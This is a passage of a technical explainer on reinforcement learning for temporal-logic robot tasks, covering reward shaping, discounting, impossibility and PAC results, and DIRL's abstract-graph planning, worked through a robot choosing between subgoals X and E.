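The SPECTRL compiler shows how closely the two rewards can match. When a run ends in monitor state $q$ with the task unfinished, Jothimurugan and colleagues give it a total reward of

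$$\max_j \alpha_j + 2C_u(d_q - D) + C_\ell.$$

The first term is the closest the robot came to completing the next subtask. In the second term, $d_q$ is the length of the longest path through the monitor from its start to $q$, $D$ is the largest such length over all states, and $C_u$ is an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$. The constant $C_\ell$ is a lower bound on the reward for finishing, so an unfinished run always scores less than a finished one.

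The second term gives the same credit after X as after E, since both are one subtask from the start. The first term depends on the closeness of a state to a target, which is 1 minus the distance between them. If the nine-room building is square, X and E are equally far from C, so a run that ends on arrival at X earns as much as one that ends on arrival at E, ignoring the obstacle. The compiler turns "or" into a maximum, so during the first stage the robot earns credit for approaching whichever region is closer.

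The same paper includes a task of the same form in open space. The robot starts at (5, 0), must reach either (5, 10) or (10, 0), and must then reach (10, 10), while avoiding a square obstacle centred on (5, 5). The obstacle is directly between the start and (5, 10), whereas (10, 0) is closer, has a clear path, and leads straight on to the goal. The learner's success rate came close to 100% in every run. The rewards again did not reflect what came after each subgoal, but this did no harm because the easy subgoal was also a good one.

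### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result. The success rates come from the 2021 talk, which used them to explain a planning algorithm. The step counts, rewards and discount factor are assumptions.

| Stage | Success rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A to X | 0.80 | 40 |
| A to E | 0.95 | 20 |
| X to C | 0.95 once learned | 40 |
| E to C | 0 | – |

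Let each completed stage earn a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and let a failed stage end the run. If the robot's current success rate from X to C is $p$, the two choices at A are worth

$$V_E = 0.95\,\gamma^{20} \approx 0.78, \qquad V_X = 0.8\,\gamma^{40}\,(1 + p\,\gamma^{40}).$$

Before the robot has learned the second stage, $p = 0$ and X is worth about 0.54. A learner that takes the more valuable option goes to E, which is correct given what it can do at that point. Once it has mastered the second stage, with $p = 0.95$, X is worth about 0.88 and becomes the better choice. X and E are equally valuable when $p$ is about 0.68.

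So the robot has to become fairly good at getting from X to C before its estimates favour going to X. But it can practise that stage only by visiting X, so it collects too little data, as in the left-or-right example. If it goes to E on 99% of its runs, it gets one practice attempt for every 125 runs. If it needs 1,000 attempts to reach a 68% success rate, that takes 125,000 runs, compared with 1,250 for a robot that always headed for X.

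With partial progress, at $p = 0.5$, X is worth 0.71 and the learner still goes to E. Even with a good second stage, at $p = 0.95$, X is worth less than E unless the robot gets from A to X on more than about 71% of its runs. The robot has to be good at both stages at the same time for X to be the better choice, while being good at reaching E is enough to make E attractive.

Discounting causes much of the difficulty. Without it, X would overtake E at $p \approx 0.19$, and its only remaining disadvantage would be the less reliable route past the obstacle.

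### What changes with a single reward at C?

If the robot earns 1 for reaching C after either subgoal and nothing for the subgoals themselves, E is worth zero throughout training and X is worth $0.8\,p\,\gamma^{80}$, or about $0.36p$.

| Success rate from X to C | E, staged rewards | X, staged rewards | E, single reward | X, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.09 |
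| 50% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 68% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.34 |

With the single reward, X is better if the robot has any chance of getting from there to C. Jothimurugan and colleagues generalise this result to tasks with a fixed horizon. If the learner receives 1 after $H$ steps when the run satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise, then a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The reward arrives at step $H$ even if the robot reaches C earlier, so discounting reduces every success by the same factor and doesn't favour faster routes.

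In the first row of the table, X and E are both worth zero until the robot has reached C at least once. At the earlier odds for random motion, which reached X on one run in 100, that takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose random motion also reaches E, which is closer, on one run in 20. With staged rewards, the learner then waits only about 17 runs for its first reward, but five out of six early rewards are for reaching E.

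In the SPECTRL experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues found that without the shaped reward, their learner could not make progress unless it happened to sample a policy that completed the whole task. The shaped reward mattered most for specifications with many stages in sequence, which also have the most opportunities to reward a wrong choice of subgoal.

A designer can compromise by giving a smaller reward for the first stage. If a subgoal earns $w$ and C earns 1, X becomes a better choice than E once $p$, the success rate from X to C, exceeds about $0.68w$. With $w = 0.1$, that is only 7%. But the early reward is then a tenth as large, so noisy estimates or a penalty for hitting something can more easily obscure it.

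Penalties can also cause serious problems for the single reward. The function in the 2021 talk gives 1 for reaching C after either subgoal, and −10 for every step inside the obstacle. With the numbers above, a fully trained robot that goes by way of X can expect about 0.34 from the reward at C. One step inside the obstacle about 20 steps into the run lowers the return by about 8.2 after discounting. If more than about 4% of runs include such a step, the robot gets more reward by staying in A. The designer has then removed the attraction of E, but the robot does not move, much like the warehouse robot that was rewarded only for safety.

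### Does the trap lie in the reward or in the learning?

X and E give equal rewards, but their values differ. In the worked example, the value is 0.88 for X and 0.78 for E. Q-learning on the pairs $(s,u)$ converges to the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably, so a learner with enough exploration would eventually go to X. The learner can still be drawn to E during learning, even though the optimal policy goes to X. The tutorial accordingly says only that a learner that visits E "by chance" "might" then have trouble.

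The optimum is right by only a small margin, however. Under the staged rewards, X is worth just 13% more than E, although the probability of satisfying the specification is 76% through X and zero through E. If the discount factor $\gamma$ were slightly lower, below about 0.987, E would be worth more than X even after the robot had mastered every stage, and more training would only reinforce the wrong choice.

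The argument about X and E correctly describes what can go wrong, but it is less clear how often this trap explains real failures. Jothimurugan and colleagues found that existing methods could not learn the running example in the nine-room building. But their learning curves plot the probability of completing the whole specification, which is zero both for a robot that always goes to E and for one that never gets out of A. The curves are therefore compatible with the trap but don't show that it caused the failures. The same methods also failed on longer specifications in a 16-room building with all the doors open, so dead ends cannot be the only cause.

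### Can the robot leave E again?

How much a wrong subgoal matters depends on whether the robot can undo it. In an example in *LTL2Action*, doors lock behind the agent. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite for agents that follow LTL instructions, uses one-way conveyor belts to similar effect. If the door to E locks behind the robot, every action from there has zero value, and no later skill can complete the task. During training, the robot loses one attempt, because the simulator can reset it to A, but after deployment it fails the task for good.

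If the door stays open, going to E first is a mild mistake, because the robot can still get to C by going back through A and X. That takes 20 steps to A, 40 to X and 40 to C. If the robot returns to A as reliably as it came and completes the other legs at the rates given above, it finishes the task on about 69% of runs that go to E first, compared with 76% of runs that go straight to X. The detour raises the total from 80 steps to 120.

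The staged rewards now make this mistake optimal. Going to E first is worth about 0.98, compared with 0.88 for going straight to X, because the robot collects its first reward early and still has a good chance of the second. Without the discount, going to E first remains better, at 1.64 compared with 1.56. The single reward at C still ranks the routes correctly, at 0.21 through E and 0.34 through X. Staged rewards therefore have the wrong optimum when the door is open, though the loss is small. When the door is locked, their optimum is right, but learning can go wrong before reaching it.

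The loss is small only if the robot learns the way back, and staged rewards give it little help. After the robot visits E, the automaton is in $u_1$, where visiting X gives no reward, so the robot has to discover a 100-step detour with no reward until the end. A reward for closeness to C can make this harder. In a square building with sides of 30 metres, E is 30 metres from C and A is about 42 metres from it. The robot would have to move farther from C to leave, so it may instead stay against the wall nearest to C.

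A time limit on each subgoal can help, but only while the robot has an alternative. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) notes that an agent generally cannot know in advance whether the environment allows it to reach a chosen subgoal. Its method abandons a subgoal that takes longer than the slowest successful attempts after training, plus a margin, and selects the best remaining alternative. A robot that finds the way to X blocked can therefore switch to E, but once it has reached E, it cannot switch again because C is the only subgoal left.

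A step limit on the whole task can also make a route fail even if its door is open. If the robot has 100 steps in total, it can finish through X in 80, but it always runs out of time on the 120-step route through E.

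## Can a better reward or discount factor remove the problem?

A better reward can make the right policy optimal, at least when the task has a time limit. But the learner cannot find out from a reward written in advance whether C lies beyond X or beyond E, because that depends on the building, not the task. Some designers use reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning and is meant to leave the objective unchanged. Others change the objective itself by adjusting the discount factor or replacing ordinary discounting.

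### Scoring how nearly a formula holds

The simplest shaped reward is the negative distance to the goal. For a robot that must reach region B, the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues suggests $r(s,a) = -\text{dist}(s,B)$, which gives feedback at every step instead of only on arrival. However, straight-line distance ignores walls, so a robot in E can end up pressed against the wall nearest to C.

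Quantitative semantics extend the idea from one region to a whole formula. They give each run a numerical score instead of true or false, and the score is positive exactly when the run satisfies the formula. In the SPECTRL paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues define the scores as follows.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| reach $x$ | 1 minus the distance to $x$ |
| avoid $O$ | the distance to $O$ |
| achieve $b$ | the highest score of $b$ at any step |
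| $\varphi$ ensuring $b$ | the lowest among the score of $\varphi$ and the scores of $b$ at every step |
| $\varphi_1;\varphi_2$ | the score of the worse part, for the best way of cutting the run in two |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | the higher of the two scores |

Distance here means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Suppose A, X, E and C are at the corners of a 30-metre square building. A run that ends on arrival at X completes the first stage but is 30 metres short in the second, so it scores −29. Runs that end at E or never leave A also score −29. A robot that walks to the middle of the building, 15 metres from every corner, scores −14 without completing anything. Used directly as a reward, this score gives no credit for reaching a subgoal and doesn't distinguish X from E.

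TLTL, an earlier method, does use such a score directly. In the SPECTRL experiments it matched SPECTRL on three of the seven tasks, at least in some runs, but did poorly on the three that needed memory. (Its policy also lacked the automaton state, so the score was not the only handicap.)

The SPECTRL compiler instead scores one stage at a time, using the formula given in the previous section. If one run earned more than another before this shaping, it still does afterwards. In a deterministic environment, this preserves the optimal policy because each policy produces a single run. In a random environment, policies are ranked by their average score, and shaping can change that ranking even though it preserves the ranking of runs. Suppose a finished run scores 1, a run stuck in the second stage scores −20, and a run stuck in the first scores −40. A policy that finishes on 40% of its runs and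 otherwise never completes the first stage averages −23.6. A policy that always goes to E and stays there averages −20, so it scores higher despite never completing the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy only in deterministic environments, though they found that the method also worked well on a robot with random errors in its movement.

### Potential-based shaping

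Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping in 1999 that keeps the optimal policy even when outcomes are random. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, which assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs roughly as much. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

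$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. (The same is true of a run that never ends, as long as the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to nothing.) The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and the best one stays the best.

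In the running example, let the potential be 1 after the robot has visited X or E and 0 both before that and after it reaches C. With $\gamma = 0.99$, first entering X or E earns a bonus of 0.99. Each further step without reaching C then brings a penalty of 0.01. If the robot stays in E forever, the discounted sum of these penalties is exactly 0.99, which cancels the bonus. If it goes to X and then C, it loses the rest of the bonus at C but receives the reward for finishing the task. The staged rewards of the previous section let the robot keep its bonus, which is why they made going to E first optimal when the door was open.

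The bonus for entering E can still mislead a learner during training, because it arrives immediately, while the penalties that offset it come later and reach the learner's estimates one update at a time. The simulator also has to set the potential to zero when a run ends, so that the rest of the bonus is subtracted. If it stops the run at step 100 and leaves the potential at 1, a robot that is waiting in E keeps an undeserved $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37.

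Because all endings must have the same potential, a bad ending can look attractive at first. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this in their coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$. Their shaping gives the robot a reward of 0.09 for every step before it has the coffee and 0.1 for every step afterwards. Stepping on a decoration ends the run and immediately gives the robot 0.9 if it has no coffee or 1.0 if it does. This is worth no more than standing still, since 0.09 a step forever also has a present value of 0.9 for a robot without coffee, but the learner has to discover that. In their experiments, shaping helped in environments with discrete states but not in continuous ones.

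### Can a potential tell X from E?

A program can compute the potential from the task automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine as a small environment in which every transition is an action that always succeeds, and calculate the value of each machine state. They point out that this calculation uses no information about the environment's states or actions. In the running example, the robot can enter the automaton state $u_1$ through X or through E. The calculation gives $u_1$ a single value, so the bonus is the same for both routes.

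A potential of this kind can also be flat. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) considers shaping by progress level, the number of automaton transitions remaining. For the task "reach this region within four steps", the automaton uses separate states to count the steps. All four have a progress level of 1, so the shaped reward for moving between them is 0.

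The potential can depend on the robot's position as well as on the automaton state, and the ideal potential is the true value of each pair $(s,u)$ under the best policy. Then the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of exactly zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. With a reward of 1 at C and the success rates and step counts of the previous section, the potential is $0.95 \times 0.99^{40}$, or about 0.64, on arrival at X and 0 at E. To write down those two numbers, a designer must know that X has a route to C and E has none. This is a good solution if the designer has the floor plan. Without it, a potential that favours X is a guess that is right in only one of the two buildings described earlier. The learner could estimate the potential during training, but then it has to learn the value of being in E, which was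 the original problem.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends automaton potentials to a robot that is unsure which automaton state it is in, by averaging the potential over the states it might be in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, covers a method that revises its signal during training. The review classes this method as replacing the reward, because the new signal is not added to a separate task reward, so the cancellation argument above does not apply to it.

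Even when the argument applies, it does not guarantee that training will find the optimum. In *RECREG* (2026), which concerns learning under safety constraints, a potential computed from the automaton made learning slightly less stable, and the algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy. A shaping scheme based on cycles was more stable and reached the optimum.

### What discounting does to a patient choice

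Potential-based shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it cannot correct an objective under which the wrong policy has the highest value. In the four-state environment introduced earlier, discounting can favour action $a_1$, which succeeds half the time, over $a_2$, which succeeds with probability 1 but has to wait, with probability $\varepsilon$ of moving on at each step. With a reward of 1 for every step in the goal, the threshold given there follows from when each action reaches the goal.

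If the system reaches the goal at step $k$ and stays there, the discounted return is $\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots = \gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Action $a_1$ gets there at step 1 half the time, so it is worth half of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. After $a_2$, the system is in the waiting state at step 1. It reaches the goal at step $k \ge 2$ if it waits $k-2$ times and then moves, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{k-2}\varepsilon$. Summing over all $k$ gives

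$$J(a_2) = \sum_{k=2}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^{k-2}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

Cancelling the common factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ leaves $a_1$ ahead when

$$\frac{1}{2} > \frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

The average wait is $1/\varepsilon$ steps, so the hasty action wins whenever the average wait is longer than $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

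| Discount factor | Hasty action wins if $\varepsilon$ is below | Average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 99 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 999 steps |

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, for example, $a_1$ has a value of 49.5 and $a_2$ only 8.9. Giving the reward once, on arrival, multiplies both values by $1-\gamma$ and doesn't change the threshold.

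This preference looks less strange if discounting is treated as a risk of failure. Alur and colleagues show that a designer can lower the discount factor in a state by adding a small probability that the run moves from there to a dead end. Maximising a single reward at the goal with $\gamma = 0.99$ is therefore like maximising the chance that a robot reaches the goal when it has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step. Hurrying makes sense for that robot, but the designer is mistaken to train a reliable robot as if it had the same risk of breaking down.

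Raising $\gamma$ lowers the threshold here without removing it, and in other tasks it can make matters worse. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, consider a task that requires the system to keep returning to some accepting state forever. Action A is certain to succeed, but visits the accepting state only every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to an accepting state that the system revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, A has value $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and B has value $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the learner prefers B when $\alpha > 1/(1+\gamma)$, a result that Voloshin and colleagues call "catastrophic myopic behavior". That threshold is 0.526 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.503 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\gamma$ therefore makes the learner choose B at a slightly lower probability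 of success, because it gives more weight to the extra visits.

### No discounted reward is faithful in every environment

Alur and colleagues proved that no procedure can reliably turn a specification into a suitable reward and discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities, although a better reward might avoid the trap in the four-state environment. The procedures they consider receive the states, actions, starting point, labels and specification, but not the transition probabilities, and return a reward function with a discount factor below 1. The translation is faithful if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the specification. They show that no faithful translation exists even for "eventually reach $b$".

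Their proof uses the same four states with adjustable probabilities. Let $a_1$ reach the goal with probability $p$, and let the waiting state keep the system for another step with probability $q$.

1. Set $p = q = 1$. Action $a_1$ always reaches the goal and $a_2$ never does, so a faithful reward must value $a_1$ more highly, by some gap $g$.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step $t$ after which all the remaining rewards together are worth less than half of $g$.
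3. Lower $q$ very slightly, so that the system almost certainly waits for more than $t$ steps. Action $a_2$ now reaches the goal with probability 1, but its return has hardly changed.
4. Lower $p$ very slightly. Action $a_1$ still has the higher return, but it now sometimes fails, so it is the wrong choice.

The argument requires only that rewards be bounded, so it also applies to rewards that depend on the entire history of the run. Giving the reward function more memory therefore doesn't help.

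### When tiny probabilities decide the best policy

Maximising the satisfaction probability directly, without a discounted reward, is difficult because the best policy can depend on probabilities too small for the learner to measure. An example in the tutorial amounts to a robot that has to get through one of two doors, with no time limit. It starts at the left door and can wait there or move to the right door, but it can't come back. One door opens with probability $x$ at each step and the other never opens. If the robot waits at the correct door, it eventually gets through with probability 1, however small $x$ is. If $x$ is one in a million, changing two probabilities by one in a million swaps which door can open, so a policy that was certain to succeed becomes certain to fail.

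Discounted reward is robust to such changes because it barely depends on whether the agent gets through. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for getting through, waiting at the correct door is worth only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one hardly lowers the return.

This instability rules out a standard guarantee called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, and the number of samples it needs has a bound that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to succeed after a million samples. If $x$ is one in ten million, the learner will see neither door open in at least 90% of its million-sample runs. In those runs it has no evidence about which door to choose, and a guess will be wrong in one of the two buildings at least half the time. The same argument applies to any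 larger number of samples if $x$ is small enough.

Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) independently showed that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "X or E, then C" does not meet this condition unless it has a time limit, because a run that has not yet reached C might still reach it.

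Yang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of samples $N$. If the informative event has probability $p$, the learner misses it $N$ times in a row with probability at least $(1-p)^N$, and then has at best an even chance of choosing correctly. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$, it therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

At 95% confidence, 22 samples are needed for $p = 0.1$, about 2,300 for $p = 0.001$ and 2.3 million for $p = 10^{-6}$. In tests of several published algorithms, the number of samples needed also rose steeply as $p$ fell.

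These are worst-case results. If every event that matters in a building has a probability of at least one in a hundred, the lower bound is only 229 samples, and a learner may do well in practice. But no one can guarantee its performance without knowing how rare the important events are.

### Other ways to discount

Most replies to these results keep the logic and add an assumption about the environment. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) turns the specification into the task of reaching a single target. Each time the automaton visits an accepting state, the run moves to the target with a small probability $1-\lambda$. A run that keeps visiting accepting states forever eventually reaches the target. A run that visits them only ten times and then fails can still reach it by chance, with probability $1-\lambda^{10}$, or about 10%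 at $\lambda = 0.99$, so the designer must set $\lambda$ high enough to make such accidents unimportant. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) proves that a high enough $\lambda$ below 1 always exists for a version that gives more frequent rewards.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang et al., 2019) uses two discount factors, a smaller $\gamma_1$ in accepting states and a larger $\gamma_2$ everywhere else. Accepting states give a reward of $1-\gamma_1$, so a run that stays in them forever has a discounted return of 1. In the four-state environment, the threshold for $\varepsilon$ becomes $(1-\gamma_2)/\gamma_2$. The right action is optimal if $\gamma_2$ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on $\varepsilon$.

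Alur and colleagues object that, in both methods, the safe setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice people choose a large default and hope it is large enough. Each environment has a safe setting below 1, but no single setting below 1 is safe for all of them. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes this family of methods as correct only in an "unreachable limit" of their parameters.

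Eventual discounting, the proposal of Voloshin and colleagues, multiplies by $\gamma$ only at steps spent in an accepting state. The time between visits costs nothing. Every run that keeps returning earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, whether it returns every step or every thousand steps, so the certain action wins in their own example and in the four-state environment. They prove that the resulting policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most

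$$2\log(1/\gamma)\cdot\sup_\pi O_\pi,$$

where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits on runs that fail. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most five such visits, the loss is at most about 10 percentage points. In the running example, the automaton enters its accepting state only when the task is complete, so failed runs never visit it, and the bound is zero for any $\gamma$. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues, which assumes a discount factor below 1 at every step. But an objective that equals the satisfaction probability also has the same sensitivity to tiny probabilities, so it can't come with a PAC guarantee either.

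One can also change the meaning of the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which "eventually $p$" is worth $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$, and "always $p$" is worth $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$. The paper shows that this logic is PAC-learnable. A reward machine can express it exactly if all its operators share one discount factor, but if the factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory.

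Discounted LTL changes the task. In the four-state environment, the hasty action is optimal under the same condition as with ordinary discounting, but it is now correct by definition. Contradictory tasks also gain solutions. For example, "Always stay in the room, and eventually leave it" is impossible in ordinary LTL, but in discounted LTL with $\lambda = 0.99$, a robot does best by staying for about 69 steps and then leaving, which scores about 0.5. Discounted LTL may suit a designer who wants promptness, but not one who cares only whether the task gets done.

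Average reward removes the preference for speed. If the learner receives 1 for every step after it reaches the goal and maximises the long-run average per step, the delay before arrival has no effect. The average equals the probability of reaching the goal, so Alur and colleagues obtain a faithful translation for reachability and, similarly, for safety. They also show that no single reward machine can faithfully translate "$b$ holds infinitely often" in every environment, because a run can visit $b$ infinitely often but so rarely that its average reward is low. They left open whether a machine built for a known set of states and actions could faithfully translate it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) addresses this question with a translation to average rewards that may use the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. However, average reward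 is not robust to small changes in those probabilities, so even a faithful translation gives no PAC guarantee.

The following table shows the values these objectives give in the four-state environment with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, scaled so that certain and immediate success is worth 1. The actual probabilities of success are 0.5 and 1.

| Objective | Hasty action | Patient action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.495 | 0.089 |
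| Two discount factors, $\gamma_2 = 0.99$ | 0.495 | 0.089 |
| Two discount factors, $\gamma_2 = 0.9999$ | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Eventual discounting | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discounted LTL, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.495 | 0.089 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1 |

PAC guarantees become possible again if the designer knows something about the environment. The tutorial lists algorithms that rely on knowing a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour, which transitions are possible, or the length of runs. If a designer knows that no possible event is rarer than one in a thousand, then a door that has stayed shut for 3,000 steps very probably never opens. In the four-state environment, the same knowledge makes any $\gamma$ above about 0.999 safe. A designer who knows which transitions are possible knows that E has no door to C, which resolves the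 running example.

As of 2025, the tutorial still presents the impossibility results as valid and describes the alternatives as promising under additional assumptions. Yang and colleagues mention a weaker option, in which the algorithm runs for a fixed time and reports how far from optimal its policy might be. This reported error can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

### With a time limit, the reward can be faithful

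Most robot tasks do have a time limit, and a limit of $H$ steps removes the conflict between reward and specification. The single reward that Jothimurugan and colleagues pay after $H$ steps, described in the previous section, is then faithful whatever the discount factor. (Besides the automaton state, the learner in general needs to know how many steps are left.)

In the four-state environment, $a_1$ still succeeds with probability 0.5, while $a_2$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{H-1}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, that is 63%, so waiting is better. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it is 39%, so the hasty action, $a_1$, is better. The designer still has to choose $H$, but it is part of the task and has a plain meaning, whereas a suitable $\gamma$ depends on facts about the environment that nobody has measured.

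The time limit also restores robustness. In the two-door example, if $x$ is one in a million and the robot has 100 steps, even the right door gives it only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Choosing the wrong door therefore lowers that chance very little, as with discounting. Events too rare for the learner to observe within a reasonable number of runs are also too rare to matter much within $H$ steps. This is why Yang and colleagues could prove that PAC algorithms exist for every specification with a fixed horizon.

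Such a guarantee describes what a learner can achieve with enough samples, and a learner rewarded only at the end may need very many before its first success. Potential-based shaping can provide earlier feedback without changing the optimum, but a potential computed from the automaton gives the same reward for E as for X.

A learner can also get more out of each run by using counterfactual experiences, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do. After every step, the learner updates its estimates as if the automaton had been in each of its other states as well. A robot that wanders into C before visiting X or E gets no reward, but it still learns how to reach C for later use. With Q-learning on a finite set of states, this method keeps the convergence guarantee mentioned earlier, under the same condition of enough exploration. In the nine-room building, the robot must still explore the route from X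 to C often enough, and neither the reward nor the counterfactual experiences ensure that it does. Planning methods explore such routes deliberately, by training each subtask separately and comparing how often the routes succeed.

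## How does planning over the specification find the right subgoal?

With a staged reward, the choice between X and E depends on the learner's early experience, which favours E. In their 2021 paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced Dijkstra-guided reinforcement learning (DIRL), which makes this choice by planning instead. DIRL breaks the specification into subtasks and trains a separate policy for each one. It measures how often each policy succeeds, then picks the sequence of subtasks with the highest overall chance of success. The policy for going to X gets no reward for visiting E, so the easier subgoal doesn't affect its training.

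### The abstract graph

DIRL first turns the specification into an abstract graph, a directed graph without cycles that has a start vertex and one or more final vertices. Each vertex $v$ has a region $\beta(v)$, the set of environment states that count as being at $v$. Each edge is a subtask of getting from one region to the next, with a safety condition that limits how the robot may travel, such as staying out of O.

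A run $s_0, s_1, \dots$ satisfies the graph if there are a path $v_0 \to v_1 \to \dots \to v_k$ from the start vertex to a final vertex and times $0 = i_0 \le i_1 < \dots < i_k$ such that

- the robot is in $\beta(v_j)$ at time $i_j$, for every $j$;
- its movements between $i_j$ and $i_{j+1}$ meet the safety condition of the edge $v_j \to v_{j+1}$.

A program can build the graph from the formula, one SPECTRL construct at a time.

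| Construct | How to build its graph |
|---|---|
| achieve $b$ | Draw one edge from a start vertex to a final vertex whose region is the set of states where $b$ holds. Any movement is safe. |
| $\varphi$ ensuring $b$ | Take the graph of $\varphi$. Add "$b$ holds throughout" to the condition on every edge, and remove the states where $b$ fails from every subgoal region. |
| $\varphi_1;\varphi_2$ | Delete the start vertex of the second graph. Wherever it had an edge to some vertex, draw an edge to that vertex from every final vertex of the first graph. Only the second graph's final vertices remain final. |
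| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | Merge the two start vertices. The final vertices of both graphs remain final. |

In the running example, "achieve X" and "achieve E" give one edge each, and "or" joins them into a fork. "Achieve C" gives another edge, from its own start vertex. Sequencing deletes that start vertex and draws edges to C from X and from E. Finally, "ensuring avoid O" adds the obstacle condition to all four edges: A to X, A to E, X to C and E to C.

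Sequencing two tasks needs care when their safety conditions differ. Suppose the robot must reach X while moving slowly, and then reach C with its lamp on. SPECTRL allows the first task to end at any moment after the robot reaches X, so on the edge from X to C the robot may travel slowly with the lamp off for a while, as long as the lamp is on from the moment it speeds up. The reward for this edge needs one extra bit of memory to record whether the robot has moved slowly so far.

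### What the graph preserves, and how large it gets

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove, by induction on the formula, that a run satisfies the specification exactly when it satisfies the graph. The best policy for reaching a final vertex safely is therefore also the best policy for the original task.

They also prove that the number of vertices grows at most linearly with the size of the specification. A formula with $|\varphi|$ operators (counting each "achieve", "ensuring", ";" and "or" as one) gives a graph with at most $|\varphi|+1$ vertices. An "achieve" gives two vertices, and an "ensuring" adds none. Joining two graphs with ";" or "or" leaves one vertex fewer than their total, so the bound still holds after each join. The running example has six operators, so the bound is seven vertices, and its graph has four.

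The number of edges can grow faster than that, and each edge may need its own policy. A task with $k$ stages and $m$ alternatives at each stage has $1+km$ vertices but $m+(k-1)m^2$ edges. Ten stages with three alternatives each give 31 vertices and 84 edges. There are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, complete paths, so training a separate policy for each path would be impractical. DIRL instead trains policies for edges, which many paths share.

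The construction creates a new vertex for every "achieve", so X and E are separate vertices here, although the smallest task automaton has one state for both. Each vertex has its own edge to C, with its own policy and success rate. A region that the task visits twice also gets two vertices. In the errand "X, then A, then E" from the first section, the robot begins in A and later returns there, so the graph is a chain with two vertices for A. The robot uses one policy to get from the first A to X and another to get from the second A to E, so it needs to remember only its position in the chain.

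Two formulas with the same meaning can have different graphs. The graph of "(X or E), then C" has one vertex for C. "(X, then C) or (E, then C)" accepts the same runs, but its graph has two vertices for C, one for each route. This difference affects what DIRL can learn about the stages after C.

### Turning success rates into distances

Suppose first that the robot already has a policy for every edge, and that its chance of completing a subtask doesn't depend on where in the region it starts. If the edges along a path have success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the chance of completing them all is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$. The best plan is the path with the largest product.

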